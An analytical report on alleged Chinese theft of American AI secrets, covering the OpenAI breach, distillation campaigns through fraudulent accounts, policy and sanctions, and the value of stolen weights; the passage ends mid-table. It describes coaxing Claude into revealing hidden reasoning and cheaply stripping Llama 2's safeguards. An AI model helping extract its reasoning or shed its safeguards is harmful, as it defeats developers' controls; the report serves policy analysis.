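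The incident has nonetheless become part of the argument about China. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser, for example, ran the same New York Times article under the headline *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who still worked at OpenAI then, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. His reasoning was sound, because if a hacker with no government behind him could read the forum, a state probably could too. The breach is evidence of weak security, but it doesn't show whether China exploited that weakness.

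The loss may not have been small, even though the weights were safe. A forum where researchers discuss unfinished work is likely to contain algorithmic secrets, and a competent reader could learn from it which ideas had worked and which had failed. There is no public account of what the hacker learned or how they used it.

### What governments and companies allege

The largest official accusation is about distillation, which involves no break-in. The White House has accused China of doing it on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases involving Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report which found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted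 from American models. None of the report's five main findings concerns stolen weights, but it has a classified annex, so members of Congress may know of incidents that the public does not.

Prosecutors have focused more on hardware than on research secrets. Taiwanese prosecutors detained an Nvidia employee in a chip-smuggling investigation, and a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro faces charges over exports to China, according to The Next Web. If the accusations are true, the two helped China get machines it was not supposed to have. They are not accused of passing on designs or model weights, and exporting a server illegally doesn't require breaching a lab.

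There is also less evidence of state recruitment than the warnings suggest. Rongshu, which offered Ding a job, was a private start-up. The Shanghai talent programme was run by the state, but Ding applied to it himself, more than a year after he began copying files. His case is therefore not an example of the danger that former intelligence officers described to Harris and Harris, in which an intelligence service finds an engineer, pressures him and tells him what to take. Those officers may still be right. Someone recruited in this way would have strong reasons to keep quiet and no need to attract investors, whereas Google discovered most of Ding's theft only after learning that he had advertised his company on stage in Beijing.

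The Justice Department argued that Ding stole to benefit China, and a jury agreed, but the judge found the evidence for this insufficient. Most official claims about Chinese theft are never tested in court. Outsiders often can't tell whether a government has strong secret evidence for such a claim or is inferring, as prosecutors did here, that a theft linked to a Chinese company was meant to benefit the Chinese state.

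### No confirmed theft of weights

As of December 2025, the International AI Safety Report 2026 identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. RAND did count leaks of models from Meta and Mistral, but neither was shown to be a case of Chinese spying.

The finding still appears to hold in late 2026. On 30 September Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked about every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights, and about their defences. He warned that if China stole an advanced model, it could wipe out the American lead with a single click. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* reports that only a few cases are known in which hostile actors are said to have stolen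 weights. That is a weaker claim than saying there are none, and the few cases may include leaks like Meta's.

Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy in Washington had commented on the letters when Alper published her article. Khanna asked about attempts, so full answers would be valuable even if no theft has succeeded. A state that badly wants the weights will fail many times, and a lab with good monitoring should notice some of the failures. If a lab reported dozens of blocked attempts, outsiders would learn that someone was trying and that the lab could detect at least some of the attempts. An answer of "none" would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that Chinese intelligence has no interest in the lab, which is difficult to believe, or that the lab is failing to detect attempts.

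Defenders of regulation who say that poor security hands American AI to China therefore lack their most persuasive evidence, a stolen frontier model. They can only point to security that a state could probably break. Opponents of regulation may answer that the labs have been vulnerable for years and no such theft seems to have happened. The strength of that answer depends on how likely a theft would have been to become known.

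### How much the silence tells us

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that China has stolen the weights of at least one frontier model. This number is only for illustration. The public will hear of a theft if somebody detects it and somebody then discloses it. Call the chance that both happen *d*. If there was no theft, there will be no confirmed report of one. If there was a theft, the chance that the public has heard nothing is 1 − *d*. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

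odds of a theft, given silence = odds beforehand × (1 − *d*)

If victims detect 20 per cent of thefts and disclose a quarter of those, *d* is 5 per cent. Odds of 1 to 1 then fall to 0.95 to 1, a probability of 49 per cent, so a lack of disclosures hardly changes the estimate. If victims instead detect 90 per cent of thefts and disclose 90 per cent of those, *d* is 81 per cent. The odds then fall to 0.19 to 1, a probability of 16 per cent, so a lack of disclosures would be good evidence that no theft had happened.

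The next table repeats the sum for two other combinations and for people who start out more sceptical or more suspicious.

| Share of thefts detected | Share of those disclosed | *d* | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 5% | 19% | 49% | 79% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 16% | 43% | 75% |
| 90% | 25% | 22.5% | 16% | 44% | 76% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 5% | 16% | 43% |

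Even if victims detect most thefts, silence is weak evidence that none occurred unless victims also disclose what they detect. If they detect 90 per cent of thefts but disclose only a quarter of those, someone who thought a theft was 50 per cent likely should still think it 44 per cent likely after hearing of none. Labs have reason to keep a theft quiet, since news of it would alarm customers and investors and invite regulation. A government that knows about a theft may also keep quiet so that it can watch the thief or hide how it found out.

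The little available evidence suggests that *d* is low. RAND's experts knew of state attacks that had been detected but not disclosed. In 2023 OpenAI told its staff about the break-in but not the public, who found out some 15 months later because people talked to journalists. Google did report Ding to the authorities, but only after going 19 months without knowing what he had done.

Those two cases can't give us a detection rate, because we can't count the thefts that nobody noticed. Labs would probably be better at detecting the theft of weights, since the transfer of a whole model is easier to spot than text copied a few pages at a time, as Ding did. A lab that discovered the theft of its best model would also have trouble keeping it secret, because it has thousands of employees and some of them talk to the press. I would still be surprised if *d* were much above 25 per cent for a careful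 operation by a capable state. If *d* is between 5 and 25 per cent, the lack of a public report should move someone from 50 per cent to between 43 and 49 per cent.

It is also better evidence about old thefts than about new ones. If China took a model in 2023, there have been more than three years for the theft to be discovered and made public. For a theft in the summer of 2026, there would have been only a few months, far less than it took for either Ding's copying or the OpenAI break-in to come to light. A recent theft is the kind that would matter, because a model from 2023 is of little use now.

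Silence also cannot raise the probability of a theft, since 1 − *d* is never more than 1. Someone who believes that China has stolen a frontier model needs another reason, such as China's abilities and motives or the labs' poor defences.

### Nightly downloads

Marc Andreessen assumes that China downloads all American AI research every night. That would mean hundreds of thefts a year, so the lack of public exposure should count against his claim much more heavily than against a claim of occasional theft. If each night's download had an independent 1 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance of a full year without exposure would be under 3 per cent (0.99^365). With a nightly chance of one in a thousand, it would be about 69 per cent. So Andreessen could be right only if each download were extremely unlikely to be exposed.

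The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that each download carries a separate risk of detection. If Chinese intelligence had one hidden route into a lab that the lab's monitoring couldn't detect, the 365th download might be hardly riskier than the first. The absence of reports would then be about as weak as evidence against repeated theft as it is against a single theft, although the spies would need such a route into every important lab.

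The behaviour of Chinese developers is better evidence against Andreessen. They are some six to nine months behind American companies. If they received American research every night, they would know about each new method within a day, and would lag only by the time it took to train a model with the chips they had. OpenAI and Anthropic also accuse several of them of distillation, which would be a laborious way to imitate a model whose weights they already had. A shortage of chips could explain part of the delay, and an intelligence service might not share what it steals with private companies. But then the downloads would help Chinese AI much less than Andreessen's remark suggests.

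None of this rules out a smaller success. China could have a copy of one model on a server in Beijing, or it could have junior informants, who would be enough to make Harris and Harris's claim true.

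## Is copying a model through its outputs a failure of lab security?

Copying a model through its outputs, known as distillation, is partly a failure of lab security. Distillation uses answers that the labs sell, so a lab could guard its weights perfectly and still have some of its models' abilities copied. The labs have failed to control who their customers are, since Chinese developers have used false accounts to buy answers that the labs refuse to sell them. Distillation is also the best-documented way Chinese companies take ability from American models, but nobody has measured how much they gain from it.

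### How one model learns from another

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at repairing software. It collects many thousands of faulty programs and asks a stronger model, the teacher, to fix them. It runs the repaired programs and throws away those that still fail. Then it trains its own model, the student, on the rest.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. If *x* is the faulty program and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's repair, training adjusts the student's weights to make this sum as small as possible:

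−Σ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

The sum is small when the student gives a high probability to each token the teacher wrote. After training on enough examples, the student tends to write similar repairs, even for programs outside the collection.

The Google researchers who developed distillation in 2015 trained the student model on the teacher model's probabilities for every option, so it also learned which alternatives had come close. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that labs don't give customers this full set of probabilities. Chinese developers therefore have to work from the text alone.

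*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that a teacher can also write new practice problems, clean errors out of training data and grade the student's attempts. Grades are useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts.

Distillation doesn't give the developer the teacher model's weights or the methods behind them. Toner (2026) explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that distillation can let a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, but not take a model wholesale. The student model needs broad knowledge from its own earlier training. The best models also need a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the student has to learn from its own attempts. Producing those attempts takes most of the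 compute, and answers bought from another model can't replace them. A company that distils therefore still needs many good chips.

Copying is also better for catching up than for getting ahead, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. This is only a rule of thumb. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it.

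### Why developers want the reasoning

Many recent models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A student model usually learns much more from the trace than from the answer alone, because the trace contains the steps it has to learn.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment that trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, either on questions and final answers or on traces from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, the model solved 3.4 per cent of the problems after training on answers and between 52 and 55 per cent after training on traces. On MATH, a harder set, it solved 11 per cent with answers alone and 12 to 16 per cent with traces. The traces therefore helped a lot with easy problems but only a little with hard ones, at least for a model this small.

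Many American labs now hide the traces or show only a summary, which helps but doesn't fully prevent copying. In the same experiment, the student learned less from summaries than from full traces, but it still learned something. Customers can sometimes trick a model into revealing its reasoning, and Anthropic caught DeepSeek asking Claude to write out the steps behind answers it had already given.

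Newer methods may make the traces less important. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), small models learned travel planning and other multi-step tasks from frontier models whose reasoning was hidden. The new method beat the alternatives, including training on full traces, in all but one setting. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (November 2026), a student model could consult a stronger model during practice but then had to work alone. It averaged 59.8 points across five fields, against 52.1 for a version that learned only from its own successes. Both papers made controlled comparisons, but all the students were small, and a company training a frontier model might gain more or less.

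### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese companies of getting access anyway through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Together they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of each company's token total, using Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

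| Company | Exchanges | What it was after | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers acceptable to Chinese censors | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer vision | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | 130–325 billion |

Anthropic gave reasons for naming these companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and found that data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

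This is good evidence that the companies collected Claude's answers on a large scale. Outsiders can't check it fully because Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, as a competitor and a supporter of chip export controls. But OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns around the same time. Google described one with more than 100,000 prompts, though it did not name the company responsible. Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads a research centre at Georgetown University, called the evidence of Chinese distillation strong.

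What the companies did with the answers is much less certain. Anthropic could see the questions MiniMax asked and the model it later launched, but not the training in between.

### What the US government added

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, signed a memorandum, NSTM-4. He wrote that foreign entities, mostly based in China, were running industrial-scale distillation campaigns with tens of thousands of proxy accounts, Asia Times reported. He made the fairly modest claim that distillation let foreign companies release products that seemed comparable "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Kratsios said the government had information about the campaigns, but his description closely resembled what Anthropic had already published, so readers can't tell how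 much of that information was new.

In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named. The agencies said that the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the "critical core" of how they developed their models.

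The agencies gave more detail than Kratsios had, listing which American models each company had used and for which skills. But they inferred the claim about the "core" from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show that the companies put a lot of effort into distillation but not how good their models would have been without it.

The dates are also a problem. The agencies listed GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but August is still late for a campaign they dated to between late 2024 and mid-2025.

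The agencies' claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 is also disputed. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, had reported the same accusation from a White House official in July. But Kimi K3 came out the month after Fable 5, and Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks this left too little time for Fable 5 to have had any effect. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model shows that a company can start collecting answers within a day. Turning them into a better model takes longer, so Lambert's doubt is reasonable, though the agencies may have evidence that he hasn't seen.

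Both government documents were released shortly before meetings between Trump and Xi Jinping. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the memorandum came a month before Trump's trip to Beijing. The timing may explain why the government made its accusations when it did, but it doesn't affect whether they are true.

### China's reply

China rejected both accusations. Its embassy called the one made in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and on 9 September the Commerce Ministry called the agencies' charge groundless. The Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman said the same day that she had not read the reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*. Moonshot declined to comment to the AFP news agency, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

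Most of the Commerce Ministry's statement, printed in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, defends distillation rather than denying it. The ministry called distillation a normal practice and said American companies do it too, sometimes to Chinese models. It described the labs' refusal to serve certain countries as an abuse of their market position.

The ministry is right that distillation is common. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes it as widespread in this year's frontier models. At least one American company, Thinking Machines, has used data generated by a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to train its own, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. But Thinking Machines could do this legally because Kimi K2.5 is an open model. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to train competing models on their answers, and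 Anthropic had refused to serve Chinese companies at all. The serious part of the accusation is the use of false accounts, which the ministry's general defence of distillation doesn't address.

### How much do Chinese companies gain?

CNAS thinks Chinese companies gain a lot from copying models through their outputs. It argues mainly that well-run companies in a very competitive market would not put so much effort into something that wasn't worthwhile. It also cites a Fudan University researcher who said that Chinese companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts", and points out that China has few firms selling the expert-made training data that American labs buy.

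The argument from effort shows that these companies gain enough from distillation to justify the money and effort it takes, but it takes little of either. Lambert describes bought answers as a substitute for compute, which Chinese labs struggle to get, and says that opening forbidden accounts is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. A company could therefore find distillation worthwhile even if it made the model only slightly better.

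The amounts are large for two of the three companies. Lambert estimated that the exchanges Anthropic reported totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. His institute used about 20 billion for one stage of training its Olmo 3 model. CNAS compares the total with the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used at the same stage for R1, and claims that even a third of it would be "orders of magnitude" larger. A third would be about eight to 21 times as large, or roughly one order of magnitude larger. DeepSeek's share, at 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, was smaller than the R1 dataset, and Lambert expected it to have a negligible effect on the company's next model.

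Training a model on more answers from a stronger one doesn't always improve it. Sometimes the answers make the model worse, and nobody fully understands why. Lambert now thinks distillation matters less than it used to, because reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of a model's final performance. He thinks it is most valuable when a company needs good examples to enter a field where American models are well ahead, such as research-level physics.

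Measuring the gain directly would require training a Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the data nor the starting model, and that a test at frontier scale would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores are ambiguous too. Chinese models do relatively well at coding and worse at abstract puzzles, which could be a result of distillation or of developers working on what customers pay for. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, also accepts that the gain is hard to measure from outside.

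There is no credible estimate of how many months Chinese companies gain from distillation. The evidence suggests that the benefit is real, and large in some fields, but it does not support the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. Toner told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be even the main reason Chinese companies keep up. If the agencies are right that the campaigns began by late 2024, today's lag of six to nine months already reflects their effect, and stopping them would widen the American lead by an unknown amount.

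### What would stop it

Tighter protection for the weights would not stop copying through outputs. A lab would have to check who its customers are, watch for the same kind of question arriving thousands of times from different accounts, and limit what its answers reveal. The agencies also advised labs to share information with one another and to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the copies learn less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information by April, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

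These measures have drawbacks that a locked server doesn't. Toner warned that attempts to catch distillers will also flag honest customers. A lab may also be unable to detect distillation, because many customers reach its models through cloud companies such as Amazon, which promise not to show customers' questions to the model's developer. In other cases, a reseller hides the customer's identity. A lab could stop most distillation by offering its best model only inside its own products, but Lambert doubts that any leading lab will give up selling access to developers.

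The law gives labs limited help. A company that distils a model without permission breaks the lab's terms of service, which is a breach of contract. Toner thinks a competitor that recreated a lab's training data this way might also be taking trade secrets, but courts have not settled whether a model's answers can be secret when anyone can buy them. Just Security finds the main American anti-hacking law a better fit, because the buyers used false credentials to get past restrictions. Either way, American prosecutors would struggle to enforce a charge against people in China.

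The remaining option is sanctions, and the Commerce Department could put the companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. But the department does not treat access to a model over the internet as an export, so an American lab might still be free to let a listed company use its models. CNAS and Just Security want the president to close this gap with an emergency order, and Just Security also proposes freezing the companies' assets if the copying continues. It warns that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

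A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), would require the government to assess these campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously a week later. It apparently had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

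*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports two main criticisms of the bill. First, it relies on breaches of terms of service, which private companies write and can change at will, so a company could in effect decide what the government punishes. Second, it sets a low standard of proof for the public list, which might rest on little more than the labs' own accusations. The critics would limit the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and would make the government publish a summary of its evidence. The narrower bill would probably still cover the activity Anthropic reported, which involved thousands of fraudulent accounts that asked for the same narrow skills.

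A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, appeared on 22 October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

### Does it count as weak security?

Copying a model through its outputs is arguably a failure of lab security. The labs restrict who may use their models, and Chinese companies got round those restrictions thousands of times. Some also obtained reasoning that the labs had tried to hide. A bank that let customers open 24,000 accounts under false names would have a security problem, even if nobody had broken into the vault. RAND's list of attacks on model weights also includes reconstructing a model from its answers.

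Distillation produces a different model, usually a weaker one, rather than a copy of the weights, and the protections against it are different too. A lab could reach SL5 for its weights and still sell answers to a distiller, while a lab with poorly protected weights but no outside customers would lose nothing to distillation. Toner treats distillation as a form of customer misuse, in the same broad category as using a model for scams. That classification is more useful, and it makes distillation a channel to China separate from weak security, as chips and talent are.

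The security reply can cite a documented Chinese campaign against American labs, with named companies and large numbers, only if distillation counts as weak security. Even then, an opponent of safety regulation could answer that the labs should vet their customers better, and most safety laws would not help with that. If distillation doesn't count, the reply has to rest on theft alone. Neither answer affects the reply's claim that a capable state could break into the labs.

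Distillation also weakens the China objection, whether or not it counts as a security failure. Chinese companies generally can't query a model until an American lab releases it. A safety rule that delays a release by a month also delays the copying by a month, so America loses less of its lead than it would if Chinese companies made all their progress alone. This point gets stronger the more they depend on distillation. If distillation were the core of their strategy, as the American agencies claim, Chinese companies would have trouble overtaking American labs that had slowed down, because they would soon run out of better models to copy.

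## What would stolen weights or research secrets be worth to China?

A stolen frontier model would be worth about seven months of progress to China at first, but very little seven months later, when Chinese labs would have built an equally good model. Stolen methods would help less at first but for longer, because a lab can use a good method in every model it trains. At present, copying everything American labs keep secret would probably help China as much as doubling or tripling its training chips. Aschenbrenner expected the gain to equal a ten- to 100-fold increase in chips. Theft would matter more if the stolen model could do AI research by itself, although a thief with few chips would still struggle to keep up.

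### What comes with the file

A Chinese lab with stolen weights would have a trained model without paying to train it. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

The lab could also remove the model's safeguards. In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the head of Palisade Research, which studies AI misuse, said his group had stripped the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves don't face the legal and commercial pressures that make developers careful. An intelligence service might value a model that helps with any hacking request more than the version sold to the public.

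Stolen weights would also make distillation much easier. Chinese developers would no longer need false accounts. They could generate as many answers as their chips allowed, read the model's full reasoning and record the probability it gave to every possible next token. A model trained on this material would have different weights from the stolen one, so they could release it with less risk of exposing the theft.

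Stolen weights don't include the training recipe, meaning the data, the order of the training stages and the many settings the lab found by trial and error. A skilled thief can work out some of the recipe from the weights and can train the stolen model further. But building a better model from scratch requires the rest of the recipe, and the lab will usually be working on a better model already.

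The thief also has to pay to run the model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, notes that developers can improve a model's answers by training it with more compute or by letting it think for longer on each question. A thief avoids the cost of the training but not the cost of the thinking. Ord's rough rule is that ten times as much thinking improves a model as much as five times as much training compute (10^0.7 ≈ 5). A thief who could afford only a tenth of the usual thinking per question would therefore get the performance of a model trained with a fifth of the training compute.

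If labs use most of their extra compute to have models reason longer before answering, stealing weights becomes less worthwhile. Ord imagines a case where training stays at the level of GPT-4 while the compute used to answer questions grows a hundredfold. The theft would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which he says falls about fourfold a year. But labs also spend a growing share of their compute on reinforcement learning, which is part of training, so a thief who takes the weights also gets its results.

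A shortage of chips matters less if China uses a stolen model for only a few purposes. A team of military hackers could run the model on far fewer chips than it takes to serve hundreds of millions of customers. A stolen model could therefore be useful to Chinese intelligence long before it did much for the Chinese economy.

### How quickly the gain fades

Suppose again that America has a steady lead of seven months, and that Chinese intelligence copies a new model on the day its training ends and has the chips to run it. Without the theft, Chinese labs would have built an equally good model seven months later.

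| Months after the theft | American lead without the theft | American lead with the theft | China's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 months | 0 months | 7 months |
| 2 | 7 months | 2 months | 5 months |
| 4 | 7 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 6 | 7 months | 6 months | 1 month |
| 7 | 7 months | 7 months | 0 months |

In practice the gain would shrink in steps. If the victim finished new models three and six months after the theft, China would stay level with it for the first three months, then fall three months behind at once.

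The gain averages three and a half months over seven months. Multiplying the two gives 24.5, so the theft helps China as much as cutting the American lead by one month for about two years. If *L* is the lead in months, the total gain is *L*²/2, so small changes in the lead matter a lot. The total is 8 for a four-month lead and 40.5 for a nine-month lead. Delays matter just as much. If engineers took two months to get the stolen model running, the total would fall from 24.5 to 12.5. If the spies took an unreleased model that was three months ahead of anything on sale, it would rise to 50.

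*AI Security Priorities* warns that a theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That is too high on current evidence, which puts the lead at six to nine months. The warning would be right if the lead grew to years before the theft.

The example leaves out any lasting benefit. China might use the stolen model to write code, generate training data or check research ideas, which would help it finish its own next model sooner. If this permanently shortened China's lag by one month, then after about two years the gain would exceed the direct benefit of having the stolen model. China could also steal again. If it stole every new model, it would never be more than a few months behind, but a lab that had noticed the first theft would presumably make the second harder.

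China might also gain less than the table shows. An intelligence service might withhold the model from Chinese companies to protect its source. A company that did get it could hardly sell it openly, because customers would notice that it answered like an American model.

### Stolen methods as extra chips

Algorithmic secrets make each chip do more. Researchers describe this in terms of effective compute, the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If a new method lets a lab train an equally good model with a third of the compute, 10,000 chips do the work of 30,000. A lab that steals the method gets the same benefit without buying or smuggling more chips.

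Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness estimates that efficiency improves by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times, which makes it ten times higher after two years and 100 times higher after four. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their methods secret, so he judged that the secrets would be worth as much to China as having ten to 100 times the compute. He thought that export controls on Nvidia chips raised the cost of compute for Chinese labs perhaps threefold. By his figures, a leak of one year of research would cancel that out.

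Aschenbrenner's yearly rate has held up well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated gains of fourfold to eightfold a year, depending on the measure and on which family of Meta's Llama models was used for comparison. The uncertainty is large, and the widest range runs from no gain to tenfold. The weak part of his estimate is the assumption that America would be years ahead. The next table shows what a seven-month lead in methods would be worth at each rate, and how long a lead his figures would need.

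| Yearly gain in efficiency | Worth of a seven-month lead | Lead needed for 10x | Lead needed for 100x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2x | 2.0x | 24 months | 48 months |
| 4x | 2.2x | 20 months | 40 months |
| 8x | 3.4x | 13 months | 27 months |

Chinese labs could be further behind in methods than in finished models, but probably not by enough to justify the higher figures. The compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year. If efficiency also rises 3.2-fold a year, effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, or about 4.5-fold in seven months. So even if Chinese labs had as many chips as American ones and poor methods explained their entire seven-month lag, American methods would be only about 4.5 times as efficient as Chinese ones. If efficiency rises eightfold a year, the limit is a little under eight times. These limits may be too low, because distillation may make Chinese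 models look better than Chinese methods alone could make them.

If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, it doubles in a little over three months. A one-off theft that brought Chinese methods up to date and doubled their efficiency would therefore shorten the American lead by about three months. A spy who kept reporting could make that gain last.

Aschenbrenner could reply that the Chinese lag is short because the secrets have already leaked. He wrote in 2024 that a failure to protect them was the most likely way for China to stay competitive. The size of the lag can't settle this, since it reflects any theft so far. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives his view some support. It models how developers with little compute catch up with the leaders, and assumes that better methods reach everyone, but acknowledges that leading companies may keep theirs secret. Followers would then catch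 up more slowly, and stolen secrets would be worth more to them.

### How much of the lead comes from secret methods?

If secret methods explained most of the difference between good and bad models, stealing them would be worth a great deal. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure this with data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted this equation:

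log(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = β₀ + β log *C* + δ + ν + ε

Here *y* is the model's score and *C* is its training compute. The term δ depends on when the model came out, so it captures progress that all developers shared. The term ν depends on the developer, and is high for a company that keeps getting better scores than others from the same compute. The term ε captures whatever is specific to a single model.

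Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little more than threefold a year. Compute efficiency varied much more between developers, by up to 61-fold, and these differences were strongest among smaller models. But at the frontier, 80 to 90 per cent of performance came from compute. The training compute of the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, far more than any company's secrets could account for. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute.

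A spy also couldn't steal everything that ν measures. Besides methods, ν includes good data and strong teacher models, which are harder to pass on in a conversation. Even within a single company, some models turned compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as others, so having a company's methods doesn't guarantee its best results. The sample ends in March 2025, though, and reinforcement learning has become more important since then, so secret methods may matter more at the frontier now.

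Earlier research estimated that training AI models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the best-known improvements from that period. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together they made training about eight times more efficient, while multiplying the separate savings would have given almost 22 times. A thief who combined the claimed benefits of each stolen method would therefore greatly overestimate their total value.

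Most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain came from the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Researchers published both advances. This suggests that the secrets from an ordinary month are worth little, but that a spy in place for a discovery as important as the transformer would be worth a great deal.

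The transformer's advantage also grew with compute. The older design needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If future breakthroughs follow the same pattern, a lab with few chips will gain less from a stolen method than the lab that invented it. The largest models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the results may not hold for models thousands of times larger.

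### Would Chinese labs find the same methods anyway?

A stolen method helps only until the thief would have found or heard of it anyway. If a secret method doubles training efficiency and a Chinese lab would have discovered it six months later, stealing it is worth as much as doubling the lab's training chips for those six months. It would be worth much more if nobody in China would otherwise have thought of it for five years.

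Most methods probably spread within months, partly because researchers change jobs. In one survey that Abiri cites, a third of AI workers with one to five years' experience had changed jobs in the past year. Confidentiality agreements can stop researchers from handing over documents, but they still remember how they used to work. Chinese labs also have able researchers who work on the same problems and read the same papers.

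Aschenbrenner would say that this describes the years before the leading labs stopped publishing. That is a reasonable argument, but if it is right, the new secrecy should have increased China's lag since 2024, and the estimates don't clearly show that it has. Chinese labs may be finding the methods themselves, getting them from spies, or buying enough model answers to manage without them.

### Stealing an automated researcher

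Aschenbrenner was most afraid that China would steal a model that could do AI research by itself. He thought China could immediately use it to build a much better model, even if its own labs had been far behind, so any American lead "would vanish". Such a model wouldn't lose its value the way an ordinary stolen model does, because the thief could use it to build its successor.

AI 2027, a detailed forecast written as a story and published in April 2025, describes such a theft. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, develops Agent-2, a model that triples the speed at which the company improves its methods. Chinese intelligence expects to succeed only once before OpenBrain tightens its security, so it has been waiting for the right model. In February 2027, Chinese intelligence steals Agent-2 and gives it to DeepCent, which leads China's national AI project.

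*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the story, gives figures for how many times faster each side then improves its methods than human researchers would without AI. A figure of ten means ten months of ordinary progress every month.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain | DeepCent | OpenBrain's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
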